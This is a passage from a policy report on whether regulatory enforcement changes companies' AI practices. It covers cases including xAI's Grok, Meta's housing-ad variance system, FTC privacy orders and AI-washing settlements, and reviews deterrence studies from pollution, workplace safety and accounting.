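California announced an investigation of xAI in mid-January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the state's laws on child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images and unfair business practices. The letter gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. The letter is a warning rather than a court order, so xAI would face a penalty only if the state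 sued and won.

The company announced in January that Grok would refuse to create sexualized images of real people, such as edits that put them in bikinis. It also said it blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal. The press reports came before California acted, and regulators in several countries were already investigating, so California's letter was at most one of several causes. The location-based block suggests that legal risk mattered, because a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to vary the rule by jurisdiction.

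In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility and was still letting paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. His office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and he said that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done.

### New state AI units

The problem with Grok's images was visible, but California would need technical staff to find out whether xAI's filters worked. A case like Earnest's is harder still, because investigators have to work out which inputs lowered which applicants' scores. Bonta said in February 2026 that California was hiring in-house experts for an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", and state legislators were considering a bill to require such a program. Bonta's office had helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

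New York created an AI enforcement unit in November 2026 to protect residents' safety and privacy, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026). The unit is too new to judge. Both states could make learned bias easier to detect as the EEOC loses many of its statisticians, and smaller states could benefit by joining their investigations. But until the new staff bring cases, companies have little reason to fear that a state will have experts examine their models.

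### The federal attempt to override state AI laws

Congress and the Trump administration have tried several ways to limit state AI regulation. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI and automated decisions to a budget bill, but Congress removed the ban in July. In September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether state AI laws obstruct telecommunications. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied in December that the agency has no authority over AI and that its question was too vague to support any action. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) also reports that 36 attorneys general had opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill.

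The administration then issued an executive order in December 2025, and the FTC proposed a policy statement on altered AI outputs. The statement could conflict with Earnest's settlement, which requires the company to modify its models where necessary to comply with antidiscrimination law.

Most of the results in this section do not depend on AI statutes. Texas used its general consumer protection act against Pieces, Massachusetts used its own against Earnest, and California relied on existing criminal and civil laws against xAI. A ban on state laws "addressing AI" would probably not affect those powers, although companies would test its limits in court. The attorneys general have more to lose from such a ban in the Character.AI bankruptcy, where they rely partly on state companion-chatbot laws to argue that a new owner must keep safeguards on the platform.

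## What charged firms did after their orders

Outsiders seldom see how a company has complied with its order. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explained that little becomes public even under the FTC's privacy orders. Anyone can read the company's own first report, but the agency releases only a redacted copy of the first outside assessment and may never receive the later ones. The other public evidence comes from a few published reviews, researchers' tests, companies' announcements, and the complaints agencies file when they charge a company again.

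The best-measured case is the Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. An outside reviewer published results, and university researchers ran their own tests.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Advertisers on Meta's platforms choose the criteria for an audience, but Meta's algorithms decide which people in that audience see the ad. Researchers had found that the algorithms could skew an ad's audience by race and sex even when the advertiser's criteria were neutral. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and settled at the same time. The suit alleged disparate treatment and disparate impact, according to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement*. Meta denied the allegations and paid $115,054, the most the Act then allowed.

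In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook agreed to modify a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found the modified tool still had demographic bias. Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop using the tool for housing ads and build a Variance Reduction System, which corrects an ad's audience while the ad is running.

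The system starts from the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ads that this audience saw. It then compares that figure with the group's share of the housing ad's impressions, which are the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. The variance is half the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs:

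variance = ½ × (|gap for group 1| + |gap for group 2| + …)

If men and women each account for 50 percent of the eligible audience's impressions, but women receive 60 percent of the housing ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent. To close the gap, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

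*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper by Meta's engineers, explains the correction. Ads compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen, and the system changes a housing ad's bid to make the ad more or less likely to win. The engineers trained one model for sex and another for race, rewarding each for reducing the variance. Each model receives a numerical summary of the user that leaves out sex and race, along with a measurement of which groups have seen too little of the ad. If the two models disagree, the system does not raise the bid.

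In a two-week live test, this reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 percent by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race. A version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54 percent for sex and 30 percent for race.

The settlement left the targets to later negotiation. If the two sides had not agreed on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and Meta would have faced the lawsuit again. They reached a deal in January 2023, after a short extension, and the US Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the judge. Each target is the percentage of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. This table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority, beside the results for two later periods.

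| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The results come from Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed and pays the firm, and the Justice Department accepted it as reviewer. Meta met every target, though by only 1.3 percentage points on one race measure in late 2023. Its results kept improving in 2024, after the targets had stopped rising.

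Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match does not show that those totals were correct. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its tests on artificial data led Meta to discover that about one in ten of its samples of eligible users fell well short of the intended size in late 2023. Guidehouse judged the error too small to change the outcome and reported that the sampling met its expected standard by mid-2024.

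Imana and colleagues checked the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf and hair products, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. They used 18 pairs to measure variance by race and 18 to measure variance by sex. Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by sex was under 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so there was little to correct.

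The researchers had no access to the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the ads that ran with the system on, which partly assumes that the system works. Even so, ads for very different products reached audiences with a similar racial mix when the system was on, which didn't happen when it was off.

### What the housing measure leaves out

The targets count impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of a housing ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. The ad's variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women see it.

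Meta can also reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group, without showing it to anyone new. In the paired tests, ads with the system on reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average and cost 12.02 percent more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. In the study, splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people from every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so making delivery fairer did not require reducing reach or raising costs.

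Another weakness is that every ad with more than 1,000 impressions counts equally, whether it has 2,000 or a million. Using data on 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19 percent of ads, as the race target permits, 79 percent of impressions would go uncorrected. They didn't find that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse's published check would not detect it.

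The measure also covers only sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act protects people on other grounds, including disability and religion. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the measure misses discrimination against people with a combination of characteristics, such as Black women. Ebadolahi recommends measuring the number of people reached and giving independent auditors the data they need.

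### Job and credit ads

Meta also applied the system to job and credit ads in the United States, though the settlement did not require it. Meta's vice president of civil rights announced the change in October 2023 in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Black users received about 43 to 44 percent of the hair-product ad's impressions when Imana and colleagues labeled it as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when they labeled it as a job or credit ad. The latter share was close to the 60 to 65 percent Black users received with the system off.

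A test of one ad on three audiences is the best evidence that the settlement's terms changed Meta's practice. The company, the technology and the ad were the same, but the correction was much weaker where no binding target applied. The test is too small to show how the system treats job and credit ads in general, and Meta may have adjusted the system since.

Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice expired on June 27, 2026. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports. There appears to be no public evidence on whether Meta kept running the system the settlement required after it expired.

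### Companies that the FTC charged again

Facebook's 2012 order with the FTC required a comprehensive privacy program and an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future* reports that an early assessment found that the program met or exceeded the order's requirements. The accounting firm PwC delivered another assessment in April 2017. According to CPO Magazine, 30 of the assessment's 54 pages described how PwC had tested Facebook's practices. By then Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users through a quiz app.

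In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. In a majority statement, the FTC (2019) also said Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules for outside companies that used its data.

The order that took effect in 2020 was more demanding. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions, and the outside assessor had a larger role. The new assessor, Protiviti, was also harder to satisfy. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti's first assessment, in 2021, called for "substantial additional work", although a Facebook executive described the order as a "watershed moment" that had led to substantial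 investment. The second order therefore probably changed how much Facebook spent on privacy.

In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed further restrictions on Meta, including a ban on making money from minors' data. Meta replied that it had spent "vast resources" on its privacy program (Insurance Journal (2023)). Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the agency redacted much of its case. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) notes that the public version does not make clear which weaknesses the assessor found. In November 2026 the two sides were still disputing who has authority to change the order. Meta argues that only the federal court in Washington does, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

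The 2011 order against Twitter followed break-ins in which hackers took over users' accounts. It required a security program, with an independent assessment every other year for ten years, and prohibited Twitter from misleading users about security and privacy. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. In 2022, it paid $150 million to settle charges that this violated the order.

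Twitter also offers a rare example of employees using an order to restrain their company. After Elon Musk bought the company, he told staff to give outside journalists full access to its systems. FTC chair Lina Khan told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees had limited that access because of the order. Khan had an interest in saying so, but her account is plausible because a binding order can give employees a reason to refuse.

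Rite Aid's first order, in 2010, came after its pharmacies threw labeled pill bottles and job applications into open dumpsters. The company had to set up an information security program and have it independently assessed every two years for twenty years. The 2023 face recognition case included a charge that Rite Aid had not implemented that program properly.

Orders probably fail less often than these three cases suggest, because a company caught breaking its order appears in a public complaint, while one that quietly improved its practices usually leaves no record. The cases do show that a company under a twenty-year order with regular assessments can commit serious violations for years.

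### How rigorous the assessments were

According to Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, the assessments missed so much because Google and Facebook chose a form in which the assessor relies on management's own statements about the privacy program. Google's statements covered seven points, including that it had a written privacy program, that employees worked on the program, and that it adjusted the program when its business changed. A security expert Gray quotes compared a similar type of certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar.

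If a company claims to require strong passwords, an assessor of this type would check that a policy exists, whereas an auditor would try to open an account with a weak password. Gray notes that a review of Uber's privacy program included no technical audit of data security. The reviewers still concluded, from documents and interviews, that the security program was reasonably designed. Most FTC privacy cases arise from something the company overlooked or failed to disclose, which its managers are unlikely to mention to an assessor.

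IAPP reports that earlier work by the law professor Chris Hoofnagle had raised the same concern. Neither critic had full information, because the published assessments are heavily redacted and the companies' contracts with their assessors are secret. PwC's thirty pages of tests may have been more thorough than Gray acknowledged. But PwC's favorable report covered some of the same years as the $5 billion penalty, which suggests that the tests examined the wrong things.

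The FTC later made its orders more specific, partly because a federal appeals court had struck one down as "unenforceably vague". Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders* says the agency told its staff to review how it wrote its orders. The detailed list of test records in Workado's order is an example of this newer style.

### What became of the firms charged over AI

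The earlier sections described fifteen settlements with companies over AI, not counting Meta's, the business-opportunity schemes and the model-deletion cases. The table sorts them by what outsiders can observe.

| What can be observed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Closed or left the regulated business | Delphia and Presto before they settled; Rite Aid, which shut its last stores in 2025 |
| Dropped the disputed practice or claim before settling | Rytr, Global Predictions, iTutorGroup, Earnest |
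| Changed name or owner | Workado, which changed its name before the order; Hello Digit, whose new owner now sells the product as Set & Save |
| No clear public evidence of what changed | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, Cox Media Group and its two partners, Rimar, Pieces |

None of the fifteen offers good public evidence of an AI control that the company built because of the order and still uses. Such controls may still exist. Earnest, for example, should now be testing its lending models every year, but its reports go to the Massachusetts Attorney General.

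Changes before settlement are easier to see, and enforcement may have prompted some of them, such as Presto's corrected disclosures. Rite Aid, however, stopped using face recognition in 2020, more than three years before its order, and closed without testing a new system under the order's terms. Evolv and DoNotPay kept selling their products, as their orders allowed. Their current advertising could be compared with their old claims, but this would not show whether they have any test results.

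Everalbum, the photo app company ordered to delete its face recognition models, had already closed the app and become Paravision, which sells face recognition to businesses. It said its newest models did not use the app's photos. The deletion order therefore had less effect on the company than it might have, although the investigation may have encouraged it to retrain its models.

### Why some orders changed practice more than others

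Meta's housing settlement had a measurable target, an outside reviewer, a deadline and a credible threat of further penalties. Most of the other orders lacked at least one of these.

| Order | Measurable target | Outside checker | Deadline for results | Threat if the company fails | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, housing ads (2022) | Percentage of ads within a variance limit | Every four months | Three in 2023 | Return to court | Variance fell |
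| Facebook (2012) | None | Every two years | None | Civil penalties | $5 billion penalty |
| Twitter (2011) | None | Every two years | None | Civil penalties | $150 million penalty |
| Rite Aid (2010) | None | Every two years | None | Civil penalties | Charged again in 2023 |
| Workado (2025) | None | None | None | Civil penalties | Unknown |
| Earnest (2025) | None, but annual tests | Optional | None | Further state action | Unknown |

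Facebook, Twitter and Rite Aid all had outside assessors and faced penalties for violations, so these terms were not enough by themselves. A measurable target probably matters most because the other terms depend on it. Without one, an assessor has to rely on the company's description of a good program, and the FTC has to prove in court that the program was unreasonable. Gray pointed out that the agency carries that burden and that there is little agreement on what reasonable privacy protection means.

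The size of the payment seems to matter less. Meta paid $115,054 in the housing case, a trivial sum for the company, and built a system whose effects independent researchers could detect. Facebook's $5 billion penalty led to heavy spending, but within four years the FTC again alleged serious gaps. In the housing case, Meta was probably more concerned about the lawsuit, which would have resumed if it had not agreed to targets.

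Targets also have drawbacks. Meta reported its test results to the Justice Department every month while they negotiated, so the final targets probably reflected what its engineers already thought they could achieve. The company then optimized for impressions, which the targets counted, while the number of people reached fell. One success at a company with Meta's engineering resources is weak evidence that targets work in general. A smaller firm might have met the same deadline by refusing housing ads altogether.

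## Statistical studies of how enforcement affects other firms

For enforcement to explain why companies in general adopt AI controls, it must mainly affect companies that no agency has charged. Economists call this effect general deterrence, and they call the effect on the charged company specific deterrence. Researchers have found large general deterrence effects from enforcement in water pollution, workplace safety and accounting. No published study appears to have measured whether an AI case led uncharged companies to adopt an AI control. The closest research tracks what companies write about AI and how investors react.

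### The basic model and the Air AI case

The standard model of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, apply it to polluters. A company breaks the law when it expects to gain more than it will lose, so enforcement deters it when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that an agency catches and penalizes the company, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation.

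Air AI sold small businesses AI sales software and licenses to resell it. According to the FTC's complaint, it told buyers they could recoup investments of up to $100,000 and more. The FTC settled the case in March 2026 for a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. The operators owe $50,000. The FTC often sets such judgments at the amount customers lost, so $18 million is a reasonable estimate of what Air AI took in.

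If all $18 million was gain, a $50,000 penalty would not have deterred the operators even if they had been certain the FTC would catch them, because it is less than 0.3 percent of the gain. Paying the full judgment would only have returned the money. If they had expected a 10 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have had to exceed $180 million to deter them.

Air AI gained less than it took in, because it had costs. If a tenth of the money was profit, the gain was $1.8 million. At the same 10 percent chance of a penalty, just over $18 million would have been enough to deter it, and a $50,000 penalty would deter only violations worth less than $5,000. Operators who expect to have spent the money by the time the FTC acts can treat whatever they will have left as the maximum penalty.

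The model omits several costs. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities* reports that the FTC sued three of Air AI's owners personally. The settlement bars them from a line of business that had paid them well. A company under investigation also pays lawyers, even if the agency never brings a case.

Publicity about a violation can cost a company more than the penalty. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recalled company lawyers saying their clients feared an OSHA press release more than a fine. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavoring manufacturer a week after one such release described the manufacturer's safety violations. Barko found that companies facing class actions lost 12.3 percent of their market value on average and did not recover it within three years. For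 a company worth $1 billion, that is $123 million, more than 500 times Delphia's penalty for its false AI claims.

These extra costs fall mostly on companies with a reputation, regular customers and a stock price. AI cases should therefore deter established companies more than fraudsters, although many of the cases so far have been against fraudsters.

### Fines for water pollution

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common pollutants every month, so the researchers could count even unpunished violations. Regulators imposed only 24 fines on these mills, averaging $48,000. The researchers compared how often mills exceeded their limits in the year after a fine in the same state and at other times. They adjusted for the season, the mill's size, how often inspectors visited and other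 differences.

One fine reduced violations across the state by 67 percent in the following year. The regulator's stronger reputation among mills in general accounted for a 64 percent reduction, and the extra response of the fined mill accounted for the rest. The reputation effect fell to about 27 percent in the second year.

The basic model wouldn't predict such a strong response unless the mills gained very little from polluting. They committed 423 violations and were fined about once for every 18, so the expected fine was roughly $2,700 per violation. Shimshack and Ward explain the response by arguing that mills don't know the chance of a fine and estimate it from what happens to their neighbors. The average fine was close to the $50,000 that Air AI's operators owe, though in 1990s dollars. But a paper mill's managers expect to answer to the same regulator for decades, so they can learn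 something useful about the future from even a small fine.

The main weakness is that the mills reported their own pollution. After a fine, some managers may have become more careful about their reports than about their discharges. The researchers found no sign of this, since mills reported violations at about the same rate whether or not an inspector was present. Regulators also fine mills during bad periods, which might have ended anyway, but the fines came more than five months after the violation on average, and bad periods seemed to last three months at most. The small number of fines, imposed by only eight of the 23 authorities in the study, is harder to dismiss.

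Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect on violations. This finding is relevant to AI because five of the seven FTC settlements tabulated earlier required no payment. An FTC order is a heavier burden than a notice to a mill, but other companies may still focus mainly on the fact that the charged firm paid nothing.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured the effect of publicity separately from the effect of a penalty. Under a common rule adopted in 2009, OSHA sent a press release about a workplace's violations to local newspapers and the trade press if the penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not publicize the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. Any later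 difference between the two workplaces' neighbors is therefore probably due to the publicity.

IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* describes Johnson's study of about 150,000 inspections. After a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

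Employers improved only where labor unions were strong. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the most likely reason is that bad publicity from a press release gives workers more leverage to make demands, and unions help them use it.

OSHA records violations only at the workplaces it inspects, and a press release might change which ones it chooses. Johnson addresses this problem formally in an online appendix. Serious accidents offer a check because OSHA inspects after a death at work whether or not it has issued a press release nearby. Inspections prompted by such accidents also became less common near the publicized workplaces, so the releases probably made work safer.

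### SEC cases and competitors' accounts

Research on corporate accounting is more relevant to AI washing, because the SEC polices both. In *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) studied companies in the same industry as one that had faced an SEC case or a shareholder class action between 1976 and 2006. They looked at accruals, the part of reported profit that the company has not yet received in cash. Some accruals depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and managers can use them to inflate profit. Researchers use "discretionary" for the part of accruals that a company's circumstances do not explain.

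After a case, the other companies reduced their discretionary accruals by 14 to 22 percent of their average return on assets. If a typical company earned $5 on every $100 of assets, the reduction would be 70 cents to $1.10 per $100 of assets. An isolated case had no effect. The paper concludes that changing competitors' behavior probably takes sustained and repeated enforcement.

The result could partly reflect conditions in the industry. When a boom ends, the SEC may find more fraud, and managers may become more cautious for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Discretionary accruals are also a statistical estimate, so unusual but honest results can look like manipulation.

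Other research supports the idea that companies respond to how closely they think the SEC is watching. Kedia and Rajgopal, in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that companies nearer the SEC's offices, or in areas with more past enforcement, were less likely to restate their accounts. The SEC is also more likely to investigate companies near its offices, so their managers may be judging the risk correctly.

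According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?*, companies that came under closer watch after the SEC reorganized in 2007 spent less on research and innovated less. Similarly cautious AI companies could drop useful products as well as harmful ones, a concern Holyoak raised in the Rytr case.

### One order that changed a whole market

YouTube's 2019 settlement with the FTC over children's privacy affected thousands of creators who were not parties to it. YouTube had to build a system for channel owners to label videos aimed at children, as Collins explains in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*. In January 2020, it stopped personalizing advertisements on those videos and limited features such as recommendations and notifications.

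Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues studied 5,066 leading American YouTube channels in *COPPAcalypse?* (2024), whose title refers to the children's privacy law, COPPA. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at children's channels with the change at other channels. This removes trends that affect both groups equally, such as growth in YouTube's audience.

Garrett Johnson and colleagues estimate that children's channels produced 13 percent less content than they otherwise would have, and that views fell by 20 percent. The share of original content fell by 11 percent and manual captioning by 27 percent. The pandemic may have affected these results, because schools closed two months after the change and children's viewing may have shifted differently from adults'. The study measured effects on videos, so it cannot show how much privacy children gained.

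YouTube changed the system all creators used, so they had to adapt or leave whether or not they feared a fine. The system still relied on honest labels. The FTC later reached a $10 million settlement with Disney over allegations that it had mislabeled children's videos, as Mondaq reports.

An AI order could spread in the same way if it bound a company whose model thousands of others build on. The developer might have to block certain uses for every customer, including those who had never heard of the case. No AI order so far does this.

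### What companies write about AI

By 2024, companies in every industry in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mentioned AI in their annual reports, increasingly among the risk factors, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026). A few companies refer to enforcement directly. Intelligize's *SEC's AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership* cites the lender Upstart, which noted in its annual report that the SEC had acted aggressively on AI washing. But a risk warning mainly protects a company from investors who might later say it hid the danger, and it does not mean that anyone has checked the company's claims.

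Karasan's *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) provides the most detailed figures, based on about 33,000 SEC filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies in the S&P 500 during that period. An AI model sorted 26,279 passages about AI, and Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had checked with some AI assistance. A passage counted as operational only if the company said it was already using AI for a particular purpose, such as routing customer requests.

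Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI rose from 29 to 185 per 100 filings. Operational passages rose more slowly, from about 8 to 25, so their share fell from 26 percent to 13 percent. Most of the added text was general or unclear rather than about plans or trials.

Enforcement probably did not cause the shift toward general statements. Karasan's yearly figures imply that the operational share dropped from about 20 percent in 2022 to 12 percent in 2023. The SEC announced its first AI-washing settlements after that drop, in March 2024, and the share has stayed between 12 and 14 percent since 2023. Operational passages nearly tripled in 2024, but companies were also adopting AI quickly that year. The yearly figures are less reliable than the totals for each period, and Karasan did not test the effect of enforcement.

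Even a clear change in wording after the cases would be hard to interpret. Suppose a payments company has claimed that its AI "catches 99 percent of fraud". After reading about Presto, its lawyers replace the sentence with "we use advanced technology to help detect fraud". The company is now less likely to face a charge, but it has not tested anything. If it had adopted a control such as accuracy testing, the new sentence might read "in a 2025 test on 10,000 transactions, our system caught 91 percent of known fraud". A study that counted bold claims would record the same improvement in both cases.

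The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) reports that Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and coauthors found companies increasingly acknowledging AI risks, but often too vaguely for the warnings to mean much. Generative AI makes this worse by making sophisticated accounts of a company's technology easy to produce, a problem that *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) emphasizes. Filings also cover only part of what a company says, as Delphia's case showed.

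### SEC comment letters

SEC staff can also question a filing by sending the company a comment letter, which doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing. Lawyers at Orrick found at least 92 comments about AI in a sample of letters sent since 2021 (Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues, *SEC Comment Letter Trend*). The comments went to 56 companies, according to *Survey of AI-Related Comment Letters* (2025), far more than have settled AI-washing charges. Morrison (2025), in *AI-Related Disclosure*, reports that more than 60 percent of the comments asked how the company used or planned to use AI, and 30 percent concerned claims that seemed unsupported.

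An SEC comment letter may do more for a company's internal checks than news of another firm's settlement, because the company has to find out how its AI works in order to answer. But it can also satisfy the staff by deleting the sentence they questioned. Because the letters are a form of supervision, they make it harder to credit better disclosures to enforcement. The pressure may also be easing. Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the SEC was sending fewer comment letters overall, though it still sometimes asked for fuller discussion of how AI regulation might affect the business.

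### How investors react

Investors reward talk about AI, at least for a while, and a penalty has to outweigh that gain to deter exaggeration. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies outside the technology sector said about AI on earnings calls with the share of their jobs that involved AI, based on employees' résumés. Talking about AI did not predict hiring for it, even two years later. The talk raised stock prices around the earnings announcement, but only hiring was associated with better long-run returns.

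*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found a similar pattern in China, with a rise and then a fall over six to twelve months. *Caught up in the AI rat race* links exaggeration to pressure from technologically advanced competitors and finds that companies that exaggerate raise more capital. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's stock price may therefore gain from a claim before investors or the SEC detect the exaggeration.

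*The Cost of AI Washing* (Zhang and Damani, 2026) examined the prices of digital tokens with AI branding after three SEC actions in 2024 and 2025. After the early actions, these tokens lost more value than similar tokens without the branding, although the SEC had not charged their issuers. The reaction had weakened by the third action. Zhang and Damani suggest that investors had learned quickly, but traders may also have decided that the SEC's cases posed little threat to tokens. Three events are too few to choose between these explanations, and a lower price doesn't show that any issuer checked its claims.

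### What a convincing AI study would need

A convincing study would compare companies exposed to a case with similar unexposed companies, before and after the case, and would measure what they did rather than what they wrote. If a state settled with a student lender over an untested model, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, researchers could find out how many other lenders test their models for bias every year. The figures below are invented.

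| Share of lenders testing every year | Before the settlement | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student lenders operating in the state | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Similar lenders operating elsewhere | 32% | 45% | +13 points |

The estimated effect of the settlement would be 12 points, the difference between the two changes. The other 13 points would reflect pressures common to both groups, such as cheaper testing software or demands from investors. A researcher who looked only at lenders in the state would attribute all 25 points to the settlement, about twice its estimated effect.

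Finding a comparison group would be difficult because lawyers across the country read the same settlements. Lenders elsewhere are therefore partly exposed, which would make the estimated effect too low. The date of exposure is also uncertain, because competitors may hear about a confidential investigation long before the public does. There are also few cases to study. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), but only a handful concerned AI, and the companies charged were in very different businesses.

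Practice is harder to measure, but outsiders can test a product directly, as Imana and colleagues did with paired advertisements on Meta's platforms. They could check whether chatbots accept users who say they are children, or whether writing tools will produce a thousand reviews for one account. Researchers could use Li's résumé method to count the staff companies hire to test and monitor models. Job titles can also be for show, so researchers would ideally combine these counts with product tests.

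The FTC's reversal of the Rytr order in December 2025 offers a natural experiment. If the 2024 order led makers of other writing tools to limit mass-produced reviews, some of them should have loosened those limits after the reversal. Archived copies of the products' terms and regular tests of what they produce could show whether this happened.

### How far the older results apply to AI

The studies of pollution, safety and accounting make it plausible that a few public cases could change the way many companies use AI. But violations were much easier to find in those settings. OSHA can inspect factories, and a mill reports its pollution every month against a numerical limit in its permit, while an employer with a biased hiring model files no such report.

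This difference greatly reduces p in the model. The mills received about one fine for every 18 violations, and their regulators knew about nearly all the violations. If an agency penalized the same share of the biased hiring models it knew about, but learned of only one in 50, an employer's chance of a penalty would be one in 900. The penalty would have to be 50 times as large to have the same expected cost.

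Deterrence should therefore be strongest for controls that outsiders can see. Journalists and officials can test whether a chatbot accepts children or an image generator undresses people in photographs, but they cannot easily tell whether a company tested its model before release or reads its incident logs. An uncharged company might quickly copy a visible limit on a product but put off testing.

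The accounting results apply best to companies' claims about AI. The same agency enforces both sets of rules, the same lawyers review the filings, and the SEC and FTC have each brought a series of cases. However, the accounting studies measured a number in a company's accounts, whereas a company can avoid trouble over AI by saying less about it. The results apply less well to testing for bias. Only two of the settlements described so far, Rite Aid and Earnest, require such testing in detail. They came from different authorities and concerned different industries, and Jennings and colleagues found that isolated cases did not change competitors' behavior.

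## What companies say drives their AI controls

Statistics can show that companies changed after a case but not why their managers approved the change, so researchers have asked the managers. After interviewing privacy officers around 2010, two scholars concluded that the FTC was one of several pressures that had strengthened privacy work. The large recent surveys on AI don't separate the effect of enforcement actions from that of regulation in general, so they can't show whether cases drive AI controls.

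### Interviews with privacy officers

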